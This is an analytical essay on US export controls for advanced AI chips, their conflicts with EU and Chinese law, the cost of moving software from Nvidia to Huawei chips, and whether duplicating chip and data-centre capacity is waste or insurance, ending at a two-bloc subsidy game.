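The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls for the US Commerce Department. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule, came out in the last days of the Biden administration. It extended licensing for advanced AI chips to the whole world, with large exceptions for allies. Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes three tiers of countries:

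| Tier | Countries | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Allies | 18, including Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom | Unlimited chips |
| Arms-embargoed countries | 23, including China, plus Macau | Licence, which BIS would normally refuse |
| All others | Including India, Poland and Singapore | Licence or limited exception, with a default allocation of 790 million TPP per country |

Total processing performance (TPP) is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The default allocation for a middle-tier country was therefore about 50,000 H100s. A government that made security commitments to Washington could get up to twice as many.

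The tiers split the EU's single market. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) lists only ten of the 27 member states as allies. A cloud company could have brought any number of chips into Germany but would have faced a limit in Poland.

Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, but on May 13 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Older controls stayed in force, including licence requirements for China and most of the Middle East, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). BIS did not formally rescind the Diffusion Rule until November 19, 2026.

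### Renting more than about 760 chips

By then BIS had a different problem, because Chinese companies that could not buy the most advanced American chips could apparently rent them in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The rule that replaced the Diffusion Rule is meant to stop companies from avoiding the controls this way, according to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026).

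A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to restricted companies. These are companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, and companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of these places. The threshold equals about 760 Nvidia H100s, at 15,800 TPP each, or around 330 of the newer B200s, at about 36,000 TPP each.

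The following examples assume that the chips are in large European data centres where Chinese-owned firms use less than half of the capacity:

| Arrangement | TPP | Licence under the new threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| 700 H100s for one Chinese-owned firm | 11.1 million | No |
| 800 H100s for one Chinese-owned firm | 12.6 million | Yes |
| 500 in Frankfurt and 300 in Paris for one firm, at linked sites | 12.6 million | Yes |
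| 400 each for two unrelated Chinese-owned firms | 12.6 million | Unclear |
| 800 H100s used only to recommend products in an online shop | 12.6 million | No, if the supplier reports it to BIS |

Sites count as linked if a network lets them share work and operate as one, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's chips between two connected buildings. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that the rule is unclear about whether an operator must add together what it provides to separate restricted customers.

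The threshold is about half the Diffusion Rule's exemption for small orders, which was 26.9 million TPP a year for each recipient. WilmerHale expects more companies to cross the new limit (*US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). But the old exemption counted all the chips a recipient bought, while the new threshold counts only computing power for restricted companies, so a data centre with 100,000 chips and no such customers stays below it.

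Suppliers must ask a foreign data centre how it checks its customers and whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls them, even indirectly. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says that the rule also covers a customer outside the restricted countries that trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. A cloud operator may therefore need to ask its customers about their customers.

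The duty continues after delivery. If a data centre bought its chips for a German bank and later rents them to a Chinese-owned firm, BIS treats the change as a new transfer, even though the chips haven't moved. Data centres that were already providing a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted companies must have a licence, not just have applied for one, by February 17, 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect. The rule does not define a significant volume, but A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) says it may be reasonable to expect the term to include anything above 12 million TPP.

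BIS also says that part of this restriction dates from 2023, when it began controlling chips exported "for an entity" based in China. It now says this control always covered a data centre where one China-based company used more than half of the computing power, and it has advised companies that broke the requirement to report themselves. Many operators had understood the law differently, with some reason, because BIS had earlier advised that renting out computing power was not an export. WilmerHale doubts that Congress has given BIS the authority for every part of the rule, since a bill to extend its powers to remote access has not become law. If a court agreed, some of the conflicts described below would disappear.

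### Singapore and four other new licence countries

The rule also requires licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass the chips on to prohibited users. This brings the number of countries covered by the licence requirement to about 45, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Even a single chip can require a licence, whatever its use.

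Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting AI technology a day before BIS released the rule. It can honour both, because the declaration doesn't promise chips to anyone, but the rule puts Singaporean companies at a disadvantage in their own country. A supplier can send monthly reports instead of getting a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent is based in the United States (National Law Review, 2026). If an American company and a Singaporean one built identical data centres in Singapore, only the Singaporean one would have to wait for a licence. This excludes companies from a market based on their ownership, which is also what American companies object to in the EU's cloud proposal.

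Other signatories of the declaration got different terms. In July 2026 BIS approved the UAE government and certain companies to receive AI chips without a licence, and the UAE reaffirmed its promise of matching investments in American AI infrastructure. Other buyers in the UAE need a licence but can normally expect to get one. Israel fared worse in one respect, because chip factories now need a licence to ship certain advanced chips if BIS has not cleared the designer. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for Israeli designers that lack individual approval.

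The five countries could also face pressure to enforce the American rule themselves. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, or blacklist companies. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use. Such rules could make it easier to comply with American law, because operators could use the same records for both governments.

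### An American data centre in Frankfurt

Suppose an American company runs a data centre with 10,000 H100s in Frankfurt. It sells cloud services to German ministries and hospitals, and rents 800 of the H100s to a European carmaker with a Chinese parent. Volvo Cars, which is based in Sweden and mostly owned by Geely of China, would probably be such a carmaker.

The carmaker's chips exceed the American threshold, and the rule does not exempt data centres run by American companies. The operator can apply for a licence or rent the carmaker fewer chips. German law does not forbid either choice merely because Washington requires it. A 1996 EU law forbids companies to comply with certain foreign sanctions, but it lists American measures against countries such as Cuba and Iran, not controls on AI chips. At worst, the operator loses a customer or has to pay damages for breaking a contract.

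Its public customers make the position harder, because of the four assurance levels in the EU's proposed cloud law:

| EU level | Can the American company qualify? | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | American requests for customer information |
| 2 | Yes, with safeguards against foreign interference | American requests for customer information, and a ban on following some foreign restrictions |
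| 3 | Only if the Commission approves the United States | Market exclusion |
| 4 | No | Market exclusion |

The European Commission counts "metadata and telemetry data" among the customer data that would normally have to stay in the EU at every level. A chip supplier in Texas has to ask the Frankfurt operator about its customers, but the texts do not specify whether the operator may send the answer to the United States. A log showing how many chips a ministry used each night looks like telemetry. A sales record showing who owns a company looks more like the operator's own business information, and the criteria for level 2 do not mention such records.

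The operator may be able to avoid the problem by checking its customers in Frankfurt and sending the supplier a signed statement that no restricted company exceeds the threshold, without naming any ministry. That would satisfy both governments if BIS accepted the statement as "sufficient information". If BIS insisted on names and usage figures, and the EU counted these as customer data, the operator would have to give up either its new American chips or its European public contracts.

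Another level 2 condition could cause more trouble. If a foreign company controls the provider, that control must not force the provider to comply with foreign sanctions, embargoes or equivalent measures, unless these are legitimate under EU or national law. An American order to cut off the carmaker could be an equivalent measure. The provider might answer that export controls are legitimate because European law does not forbid them. It might also argue that Washington has power over it because it holds American chips, not because it has an American owner.

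That second argument also shows a limit of European ownership. The American rule applies to whoever possesses the chips, so a French-owned provider that qualified for level 3 while using Nvidia chips would still need an American licence to rent 800 H100s to the same carmaker. Joint ventures such as S3NS, which the French company Thales runs in partnership with Google, may allow American technology to qualify for level 3, but the chips remain under American jurisdiction.

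Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response To US AI Bans* (2026) predicts that the main conflict at level 2 will come from a different American law, the CLOUD Act, which lets US authorities order American-controlled providers to hand over data wherever they store it. Level 2 requires a provider to prevent such access. Encryption can do this for stored files if only the customer holds the keys. Preventing access is harder for an AI service because chips normally have to process the data in readable form, though special hardware can shield it from the operator.

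A company that cannot offer level 2 safeguards loses contracts but breaks no law. It faces legal danger only if it promises those safeguards and then receives an American order that contradicts them. No provider has promised anything under the new system yet, because the EU has not adopted it.

### Huawei chips and Chinese countermeasures

American guidance on Huawei chips comes closer to a direct legal conflict. On May 13, 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule and warned companies about Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. Mondaq's *US Commerce Department Announces New Export Compliance Expectations Related To Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that BIS presumes US law covers all advanced AI chips from Chinese companies. The warning applies worldwide, and covers selling, financing, storing and transporting the chips as well as using them. BIS first announced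 that using Ascend chips anywhere violated US export controls, then softened this to a warning of risk. A buyer can reduce the risk by asking the supplier for proof of the necessary US authorisations or by applying for a licence.

Eight days later, China's commerce ministry replied that anyone who carried out the American measures, or helped to, might be breaking China's law against foreign sanctions. A Malaysian bank with branches in New York and Shanghai, for example, risks American penalties if it installs Huawei chips, and Chinese penalties if it cancels an order for them because of the guidance. But if it finds Nvidia's chips better or cheaper, it can buy those without breaking either law. The conflict therefore depends partly on a company's reasons, which officials may find hard to prove.

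The guidance already seems to influence what governments say in public. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that a national AI project would use up to 3,000 Ascend chips. The minister's office retracted the remarks a day later, Bloomberg reported.

The rules conflict most sharply inside China, where officials have told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese chips. A local operator with no American business can ignore BIS, but an American company helping to run such a data centre would find it hard to obey both governments. Few companies are likely to be in that position. Most will choose one market or set up separate businesses, so the legal conflict ends up excluding companies from markets.

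In other cases, both governments' rules apply without contradicting each other. Suppose a Chinese developer wants to run a large unpublished model on 800 rented H100s in Thailand. The American rule would require a licence for the chips, and China's draft export controls could require another for the model. The developer could obey both, but either government could stop the project.

### Location tracking in Nvidia's chips

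American officials want to track where exported chips end up, but Chinese officials do not want anyone to monitor them through foreign chips. In May 2025, US senators introduced a bill that would require advanced chips to include location verification. On July 31, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited the American calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors or switches for disabling them remotely.

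Chinese suspicions understandably grew. In August 2025, Reuters reported that US authorities had hidden tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers. The devices were in the packaging and sometimes inside the servers, so they are not evidence that Nvidia had altered its chips. In December, Reuters reported that Nvidia had developed optional software that could show which country a chip was in. Nvidia planned to offer it first for its Blackwell chips, which US rules kept out of China.

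Optional software creates no legal conflict because customers can decline it. A conflict would arise if American law required location checks in every exported chip and China banned chips that had them. Nvidia could then not sell those chips in China, even with an American licence. A data centre in Thailand or Brazil could still use them, unless its Chinese customers refused to put their data on chips with location checks.

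The American conditions for selling directly to China raise a similar difficulty. Since January 2026, BIS has considered licences case by case for the H200 and similar chips. An independent laboratory in the United States must first test the product to verify its performance and security, and the Chinese buyer must have procedures for screening its own customers. But sending the chip through an American laboratory may not reassure a Chinese regulator who already suspects a backdoor. If China then discouraged purchases, the sale would fail even though neither government had banned it.

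### Moving software between Nvidia and Huawei

Even without these rules, a developer could not simply replace Nvidia's chips with Huawei's. Most AI developers write their programs with PyTorch, a free toolkit that passes each calculation to the chipmaker's software, called CUDA at Nvidia and CANN at Huawei. A model that uses only standard calculations may need few changes. But developers of the most advanced models also write special code for the slowest steps, which they have to rewrite and tune for each kind of chip. They must then check that small differences in rounding have not made the results worse.

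The best-known failure involves the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but that it ran into persistent technical problems. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still could not complete a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia's chips for training and used Huawei's for inference. The newspaper's sources blamed these problems for delaying a model that DeepSeek had planned to release in May.

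Huawei's own engineers have done better. In *Pangu Ultra MoE*, a paper from May 2025, they reported training a model with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 Ascend chips, which reached 30% of their theoretical top speed. Meta reported 38% to 43% for its largest Llama 3 model on H100s in 2024. Huawei's model was of a type that is harder to run efficiently, so the chips and their software cannot account for the whole difference. The result shows that a team with enough expertise can train a large model on Huawei's system, but DeepSeek's difficulties at about the same time suggest that other companies could not easily acquire that expertise.

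Neither case includes the cost of moving software, but a hypothetical example shows that small companies would suffer most. If ten engineers, each costing $300,000 a year, need six months to move a program, the work costs $1.5 million. That adds 1.5% to a $100 million chip budget, but 50% to a $3 million one. Small companies would therefore stay with the system they know unless someone else did the work. Huawei announced in August 2025 that it would publish the code of CANN, which could let outside programmers share some of the effort.

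Many users, such as a hospital that sends questions to a model over the internet, would not notice which chips produce the answers. Inference is also easier to move between chip systems than training, as DeepSeek's choice suggests. The incompatibility mostly affects developers and cloud companies, and it raises their costs more when export controls or purchasing rules force them to support both systems.

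### Evidence to look for in 2027

Licensing decisions on foreign data centres will be the first real test. BIS says it will judge applications case by case, but according to Legal 500, BIS has not said which factors it will consider. If most operators with Chinese-owned customers have licences soon after February 17, 2027, they will have faced delays and paperwork but lost few customers. If BIS refuses many applications, exclusion from the market will be widespread. The licence conditions will matter as much as the number of approvals, especially whether BIS accepts a general statement from a European operator or demands the names of its public customers. Companies can ask for clearer rules by submitting comments to BIS until January 19.

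Europe's final cloud law will have to make clear whether ownership records and usage figures count as customer data, and whether an American export control is a "legitimate" restriction at level 2. The two members leading the European Parliament's work on the law presented their draft report on November 11. They want accredited auditors to apply common standards so that providers cannot shop around for the easiest label, according to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026). Mondaq's *European Commission’s Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026) gives late 2027 as the target for adoption, so companies may have to comply with the American rule for many months before they know what Europe will require.

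An independent team could measure the technical barrier without government approval by moving the same training program from Nvidia's system to Huawei's and publishing the engineering hours, the speed before and after tuning, and the number of failed runs. Repeating the test with a small model, a large one and an ordinary inference service would show whether the barrier is minor or high enough to keep most developers on one side.

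## Does building the same capacity several times waste money or buy security?

The United States, China, Japan, South Korea and the EU are all subsidising chip factories, and many smaller states are paying for AI data centres. Much of this capacity will do work that facilities elsewhere could do, often more cheaply. This duplication is wasteful while trade is normal, but a second source becomes very valuable if a supplier or its government stops deliveries. The available estimates suggest that making every region self-sufficient would be extremely expensive, while a few well-chosen backups could pay for themselves. Many current projects add less security than their budgets suggest, because they depend on the same foreign suppliers as the capacity they are meant to replace.

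### Why chips are expensive to duplicate

A new chip factory costs around $20 billion, according to Bown and Wang (2024). The owner pays most of that before selling any chips, so the cost of each wafer depends on how many the factory makes. If the owner writes off $20 billion over ten years, the building and machines cost $2 billion a year, or $4,000 per wafer if the factory makes 500,000 wafers a year. If a second government builds an identical factory and takes half the customers, each factory makes 250,000 wafers a year and the fixed cost rises to $8,000 per wafer.

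Factories also improve with practice, as engineers learn which settings ruin chips. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026) uses prices from 2004 to 2019 to estimate that a producer's costs fall by about 22% each time its experience doubles. Suppose the world needs 4 million wafers of one kind. A single producer making them all would double its experience two more times than each of four producers making 1 million. If the four learned nothing from one another, their costs would end up about 64% higher than the single producer's.

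That penalty is uncertain. Goldberg, Juhasz and colleagues (2025) estimated learning rates from 10% to 44% in *International Spillovers of Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, depending on which kinds of learning they allowed for. At 10%, the four producers' costs would be only 23% higher.

Producers also learn from foreign rivals, probably through shared customers, suppliers and recruits. In the 2025 estimates, a wafer made abroad added about 5% as much to a firm's experience as one the firm made itself. Foreign production would therefore add little to the experience of each of four equal producers, but a newcomer with 1% of the world's output would get more than four-fifths of its experience that way. Goldberg and colleagues found no country outside the United States that had developed a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. Duplication is therefore most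 expensive for a country that attempts it alone or that other countries have cut off.

The supply of experienced engineers is another limit. A company that opens plants in three countries has to divide its best people among them or train new ones, and governments that subsidise rival plants may partly be bidding for the same staff. AI development has a similar problem, since research staff account for a quarter to half of the cost, according to estimates that Woodward and Rogoyski cite.

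### What a second source is worth

One argument for paying for duplicate capacity is that a chip shortage can do far more damage than the missing chips are worth, because a single missing chip can hold up a whole car. After the pandemic disrupted chip supplies, German car production fell to its 1975 level, according to the European Court of Auditors' *The EU's strategy for microchips* (2025).

Spare capacity works like insurance. It pays for itself when

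p × s × L > C

where p is the yearly risk of a cut-off, L the loss it would cause, s the share of that loss the capacity would prevent, and C its extra cost each year. Suppose the capacity costs $2 billion a year more than relying on the existing supplier, and a cut-off would cost the country $50 billion:

| Share of the loss prevented | Saving in a cut-off | Capacity pays if the yearly risk is above |
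|---|---|---|
| All | $50 billion | 4% |
| Half | $25 billion | 8% |
| A quarter | $12.5 billion | 16% |
| None | $0 | Never |

The $20 billion factory above costs $2 billion a year if it earns nothing, but most backup factories would sell chips in normal years. If sales covered three-quarters of that cost, the premium would fall to $500 million, and a factory that prevented the whole loss would be worthwhile at a risk of 1%. A plant that can almost compete commercially is therefore much cheaper insurance than one that stands idle.

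A plant may prevent only a small share of the loss at first. The auditors note that chips vary greatly and that converting a production line takes time, even between products that seem similar. A country with many factories could still wait months for the chip it lacks. For short interruptions, a stockpile may provide the same protection for less money.

Building the capacity may also change the risk of being cut off. A rival gains less by cutting off a country that has prepared, which should make an attempt less likely. But *The Fragmentation Paradox (2025)*, a study of trade and conflict between the United States and China, finds that decoupling can make escalation more likely, because countries that depend less on each other have less reason for restraint. Suppose a cutoff would cause a $50 billion loss and has a 10% chance of happening each year. A plant that prevented half the loss would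 save an average of $2.5 billion a year and cost $2 billion a year. If building it raised the risk to 12%, the average yearly loss would fall from $5 billion to $3 billion, and the saving would equal the cost.

### What full self-sufficiency would cost

The best-known estimate comes from *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* (2021), by the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies. The report calculates that giving each region its own complete supply chain would have required at least $1 trillion in extra upfront investment and raised chip prices by 35% to 65%.

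BCG and SIA calculated that meeting 2019 demand with local production would cost $900 billion to $1.2 trillion upfront, plus $45 billion to $125 billion a year. MUFG's *The staggering cost of semiconductor self sufficiency* (2022) explains that they gave a range because they did not know how many local companies each region would need at each stage. The whole industry's profit in 2019 was $126 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Industry study details semiconductor industry globalization problem*, so the highest annual cost would have consumed almost all of it.

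The estimate is useful as an upper limit, but hardly any government follows the policy it describes. It also covers only costs. To judge whether the money would be well spent, a government would need to subtract the losses from shortages that local factories would prevent. BCG's *Strengthening the global semiconductor supply chain* puts the cost of making all the chips that the United States uses at more than $1 trillion over ten years, including over $400 billion in government incentives. BCG instead supported the narrower goal of a minimum capacity for the advanced chips in defence systems, aerospace and critical infrastructure.

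The 2021 figures also predate the boom in AI chips. A later BCG report repeated the figure of roughly $1 trillion, describing it as the efficiencies that companies have gained from a global supply chain. A forecast cited by the auditors puts worldwide investment in chip production at about €2.2 trillion between 2024 and 2032. The 2021 estimate of the upfront cost of self-sufficiency is about half that, which suggests that the industry could afford to duplicate selected stages, but not everything for today's much larger market.

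### How one country's subsidies affect others

*Technology Rivalry and Resilience Under Trade Disruptions* (Miao, 2024) comes closest to quantifying whether duplicate capacity is worth building as insurance. In its model, chipmakers decide where to build before they know whether trade will be disrupted. If it is, they can sell only where they have a factory. A 25% subsidy for new factories, the rate in the US CHIPS Act of 2022, is best for the United States if the risk of disruption is 35%. At that risk, the subsidy would raise American welfare by 6%, with most of the gain coming from resilience and about 15% from faster innovation.

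A lower risk justifies a smaller subsidy. At a 20% risk, and leaving innovation aside, the best subsidy rate is about 9% if two companies can make the most advanced chips and 20% if only one can. These risks are not directly comparable with the 4% in the earlier example, because they apply to one round of investment in the model, which may be shorter or longer than a year.

Miao also finds that, with a 20% risk of disruption, a 25% American subsidy would raise consumer welfare in other countries by 4.6%, mostly because better chips would arrive sooner. Foreign buyers can use the extra capacity as long as trade continues. But the model covers only the stage at which factories print chips onto wafers, so an American factory that ran out of Japanese chemicals, or had to send its chips to Taiwan for packaging, would provide less security than the model assumes. On the other hand, Miao measures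 benefits to consumers, so the value of chips to the armed forces would be additional.

A subsidy's effect on foreigners also depends on whether companies keep sharing knowledge. If they do, a subsidised factory can help its foreign rivals learn. If governments or companies block this sharing, those rivals mainly lose customers, although foreign buyers may still get cheaper chips. Goldberg and colleagues have not yet calculated which effect would be larger if many countries subsidised at once.

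*Optimal Trade and Industrial Policies in the Global Economy (2024)* does make such a calculation, for industry as a whole. It shows how welfare changes when governments can set a separate subsidy for each industry:

| | Only the United States and China subsidise | All countries subsidise |
|---|---|---|
| United States | +1.28% | +1.31% |
| China | +3.31% | +2.42% |
| European Union | −0.51% | +1.03% |
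| Japan | −0.61% | +1.14% |
| India | −0.50% | +2.56% |

On these figures, the EU and Japan lose by staying out, and every economy in the table is better off when all subsidise than when none does. Much of the benefit depends on choosing the right industries. If each government had to subsidise all manufacturers at the same rate, the EU's gain would fall to 0.53% and Japan's to 0.30%.

Actual subsidies seem to have been worse than these ideal ones. Rotunno, Ruta and Verma (2026), in *Industrial Policy and Trade Tensions in Strategic Sectors*, estimated what governments spent on subsidies between 2015 and 2023 and simulated the long-run effects. In the simulation, real wages rose on average because some of the money went to industries that become more productive as they grow. But the subsidies cost more than this gain, so the world was worse off overall. When they added the tariffs that the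 United States and China had imposed by March 2026, world real income fell by 0.3%.

This is a serious warning about uncoordinated spending, but it does not show that the money bought no security, because Rotunno and colleagues count productivity gains and leave out the value of a secure supply. The policies would make up for a loss of 0.3% of income a year if they removed, for example, a 3% yearly risk of losing a tenth of income. The data are also rough, because they inferred subsidy amounts from the number of announcements, excluded tax breaks and cheap loans, and grouped chips with other electronics.

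*Revisiting Strategic Protectionism in Network Markets (2026)* gives another reason why rival subsidies might help. Some products become more useful as more people use them, and companies left to themselves make too few of these. Competing national policies can then leave both importers and exporters better off than no policy would. This partly applies to AI chips, since widely used chips attract more software. But the argument is theoretical, so we can't tell from it whether governments are already subsidizing too much.

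Splitting world trade into blocs looks more clearly harmful. Serfaty and Stumpner (2026), in *Geoeconomic Fragmentation in a Multi-Country GVC Model*, find that it lowers world trade and welfare, and that the damage is greater when governments raise non-tariff trade costs than when they impose tariffs. Tariffs raise revenue, whereas the months a company spends getting a licence are lost. Neutral countries usually gain, which gives bloc members a reason to leave. These results cover all trade, not just chips, and again measure losses in normal times without counting the value of protection in a crisis.

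### What the first EU Chips Act achieved

The EU wanted to make 20% of the world's chips by value in 2030. Its share was 9.8% in 2022, according to Evertiq's *Europe's semiconductor target appears out of reach* (2025), and the European Commission forecast only 11.7% for 2030. The European Court of Auditors therefore concluded that the Chips Act of 2023 was very unlikely to be enough to meet this target. An earlier strategy had also failed. European capacity grew by 63% between 2012 and 2022, but the EU's share fell because other regions built faster.

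The planned budget was always too small for the target of a 20% share. The EU hoped for at least €86 billion of public and private money by 2030, but ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, had estimated in 2022 that reaching 20% would require about €251 billion and that even keeping an 8% share would take €63 billion.

The auditors also found that the Commission was responsible for only about 10% of the public funding and had no mandate to coordinate what member states spent. It lacked complete figures for the total and had no information on national tax breaks for chipmakers, although two companies in the Netherlands alone received €3.1 billion in such breaks between 2018 and 2022. It therefore could not reliably tell where national projects overlapped. These findings are good evidence of poor coordination, but they do not show how much duplication there was.

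Some of the most important plants did not go ahead as planned. At the time of the audit, the Commission was following 29 current or possible investments, 13 of them considered the first of their kind in Europe. Only four of the 13 had approval for state aid. Just two were meant to make the most advanced chips, and the chipmaker had put both on hold. Intel's abandoned German factory was presumably one of them. A cancelled plant may cost taxpayers little if the state has not yet paid, but the country has still spent years planning for protection it will not get.

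Subsidies can also go to projects that companies would have paid for themselves. The auditors found that 14 large recipients of public money contributed about €2.70 for each public euro between 2014 and 2020, but planned to contribute about €1.50 for 2021 to 2027. The drop could mean that governments are now supporting riskier projects, or that companies have learned to ask for more. The auditors regarded paying for existing plans as a real risk but did not estimate how often it happened.

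An Austrian official told the news agency APA that the 20% target had been unrealistic from the start and that the EU was no longer pursuing it, according to news.at's *Österreich könnte von geplantem "Chips Act 2.0" stärker profitieren*. Market share was also a poor measure of security, because a region with 12% of the market could be safer than one with 20% if its factories made the chips that its hospitals and carmakers could not replace. APA-OTS's *Regionen fordern Zwölf-Monats-Frist und eigenes Halbleiterbudget für Chips Act 2.0* (2026) reports that on December 2, 2026, the Committee of the Regions asked the EU not to concentrate only on the most advanced chips in its planned Chips Act 2.0, arguing that Europe's established strengths do most to protect its key industries. The politician who led the committee's work on the opinion comes from Saxony, which has one of Europe's largest chip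 clusters and would benefit from this, but the carmakers' shortages support the argument.

### Public data centres and the cost of the frontier

Knowing how heavily publicly funded AI data centres are used would help to show whether they are a reserve or a surplus, but reliable figures for China and Europe are scarce. Low use makes each hour of computing much more expensive. Woodward and Rogoyski put the price of a cluster of 100,000 AI chips at $3 billion to $5 billion. At $4 billion, written off over four years, the cluster costs $1 billion a year before electricity and staff. If customers use 80% of the available time, each hour of use on one chip costs about $1.40. At 20%, it costs about $5.70, well above the $2 an hour assumed earlier for rented H100s.

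Low use of a computing centre isn't always a sign of waste. The centre may have just opened, or its operator may be holding capacity back for emergencies. It may also have chips that developers find hard to program, in which case the spare capacity would be of little use in a crisis. A busy centre can be the better reserve if the government is allowed to interrupt ordinary users, as the EU can on its shared supercomputers. The centre then covers part of its costs in normal years and is still available when needed.

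Idle AI chips are particularly bad insurance because they can train leading models for only about four years, while a chip factory can supply carmakers for much longer.

Duplicating the most advanced AI development costs even more. Training costs have multiplied by an average of 2.4 each year since 2016, according to a figure Woodward and Rogoyski cite. If that continues, a country that matched the leaders today would need almost 14 times as much money for a training run to match them again in three years. A data centre that uses a gigawatt of electricity costs close to $40 billion. Some of these figures come from a consultancy and are only approximate.

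A model slightly behind the leaders is much cheaper. If algorithms keep improving at their recent rate, a country willing to wait two years would need only about an eighth of the computing power to train an equally capable model, even before counting savings from cheaper chips. For most public services, though not for network defence, waiting would be better value than trying to keep up with the leaders.

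### Backups that fail at the same time

A second plant adds no security against an event that would stop both. Suppose two plants each have a 10% chance of stopping in a given year for unrelated reasons, such as a fire or a strike. Both would stop in 1% of years. If both also need a gas from a single supplier, and there is a 5% chance each year that the gas is unavailable, both would stop in about 6% of years. Building a third plant would lower the chance of all the plants stopping to just over 5%. Adding a second, independent gas supplier with the same 5% risk would cost less and lower it to a little over 1%.

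The following cases differ in the same way:

| Duplicate | What it protects against | What could still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Infineon's factory for gallium nitride chips in Austria | Loss of foreign factories | China makes 95% of the world's refined gallium |
| European AI gigafactories | Sudden loss of rented computing power | A halt to deliveries of American-designed chips, once the old ones wear out |
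| TSMC's Arizona factory, before its packaging plants open | Very little | A blockade of Taiwan |
| Galileo, Europe's navigation satellites | An American decision to switch off GPS | Nothing under American control that GPS also needs |
| A downloaded open-weight model | An order withdrawing a foreign model | A lack of chips to run it on |

The Austrian government is supporting Infineon's factory with €319 million. The factory cannot protect customers from a Chinese ban on gallium exports unless someone also stores the metal or refines it outside China, though it could be a good investment for other reasons.

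Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system, is a better precedent for useful duplication. Woodward and Rogoyski recall that the United States deliberately made civilian GPS signals less accurate until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China built or revived their own systems, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. The Europeans were American allies, but they could not be certain that Washington would never deny them GPS. Galileo gives them a service that Washington does not control.

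Most sovereign AI projects have not achieved that kind of independence. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, found that about 70% of the projects it tracked had a foreign partner, usually an American one. A national data centre may give a government more legal control over its data, but according to Woodward and Rogoyski, the think tank concluded that such projects mostly replace one form of dependence on American technology with another.

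### Data that would settle the question

Governments could answer much of this question with information that they or their contractors already have. Operators of public data centres could publish how many chip-hours customers used each month, how long customers waited, and how much capacity was idle because it was reserved, broken or unwanted. A centre with long queues and a tested plan for emergencies would be a good reserve, but it would be hard to defend a centre that had no such plan and stayed mostly empty for two years after opening.

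The most useful figure for each subsidised factory is how much more it costs per year, after sales, than buying the same chips abroad. Officials would also need a list of the inputs that come from a single country and the number of weeks the factory could run without each one. They could test this information by asking the factory to produce an unfamiliar but essential chip and timing how long it took. If a plant would stop after three weeks without a foreign chemical, officials should build up a larger stock of that chemical before supporting a second plant.

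Researchers could find out what subsidies add by comparing applicants that narrowly won support with those that narrowly missed it, as with Britain's chip orders, and counting how many built their factories anyway. The EU would first have to collect the national spending figures that its auditors could not find.

The yearly risk of a cut-off will remain a matter of judgement, because there have been too few cut-offs to calculate a rate. Governments could still publish the range of risk they assume and the loss they expect, so that outsiders could challenge the figures. In the $2 billion example, a minister who believed that the capacity would prevent half the loss would have to argue that the yearly risk was above 8% to justify building it.

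## Do national programmes set off races?

National AI programmes could set off three kinds of race. Governments could outbid one another to attract chip factories, compete for chips and memory while both are scarce, or push developers to build more capable AI before safeguards are ready. Evidence for one race is not evidence for the others, and they can have opposite effects. For example, a subsidy race eventually lowers chip prices by adding factories, whereas a rush to buy scarce chips raises them.

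Governments seem to follow one another in offering subsidies, although common shocks such as the pandemic could explain much of the pattern. The shortages of 2026 come mostly from private demand. Companies have their own strong reasons to race towards more capable AI, and it is unclear how much national programmes add.

### Two blocs and a choice about subsidies

Suppose two blocs each decide whether to subsidise chip factories. The numbers show how well each bloc does overall, counting both the cost of the subsidy and the value of the factories:

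| | B holds back | B subsidises |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 6, B gets 12 |
| A subsidises | A gets 12, B gets 6 | A gets 7, B gets 7 |

Bloc A does better by subsidising, whether or not B does. If B holds back, A gets 12 instead of 10, because it attracts factories that B would otherwise have had. If B subsidises, A gets 7 instead of 6. B faces the same choice, so both subsidise and get 7 each, although each would get 10 if neither did. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

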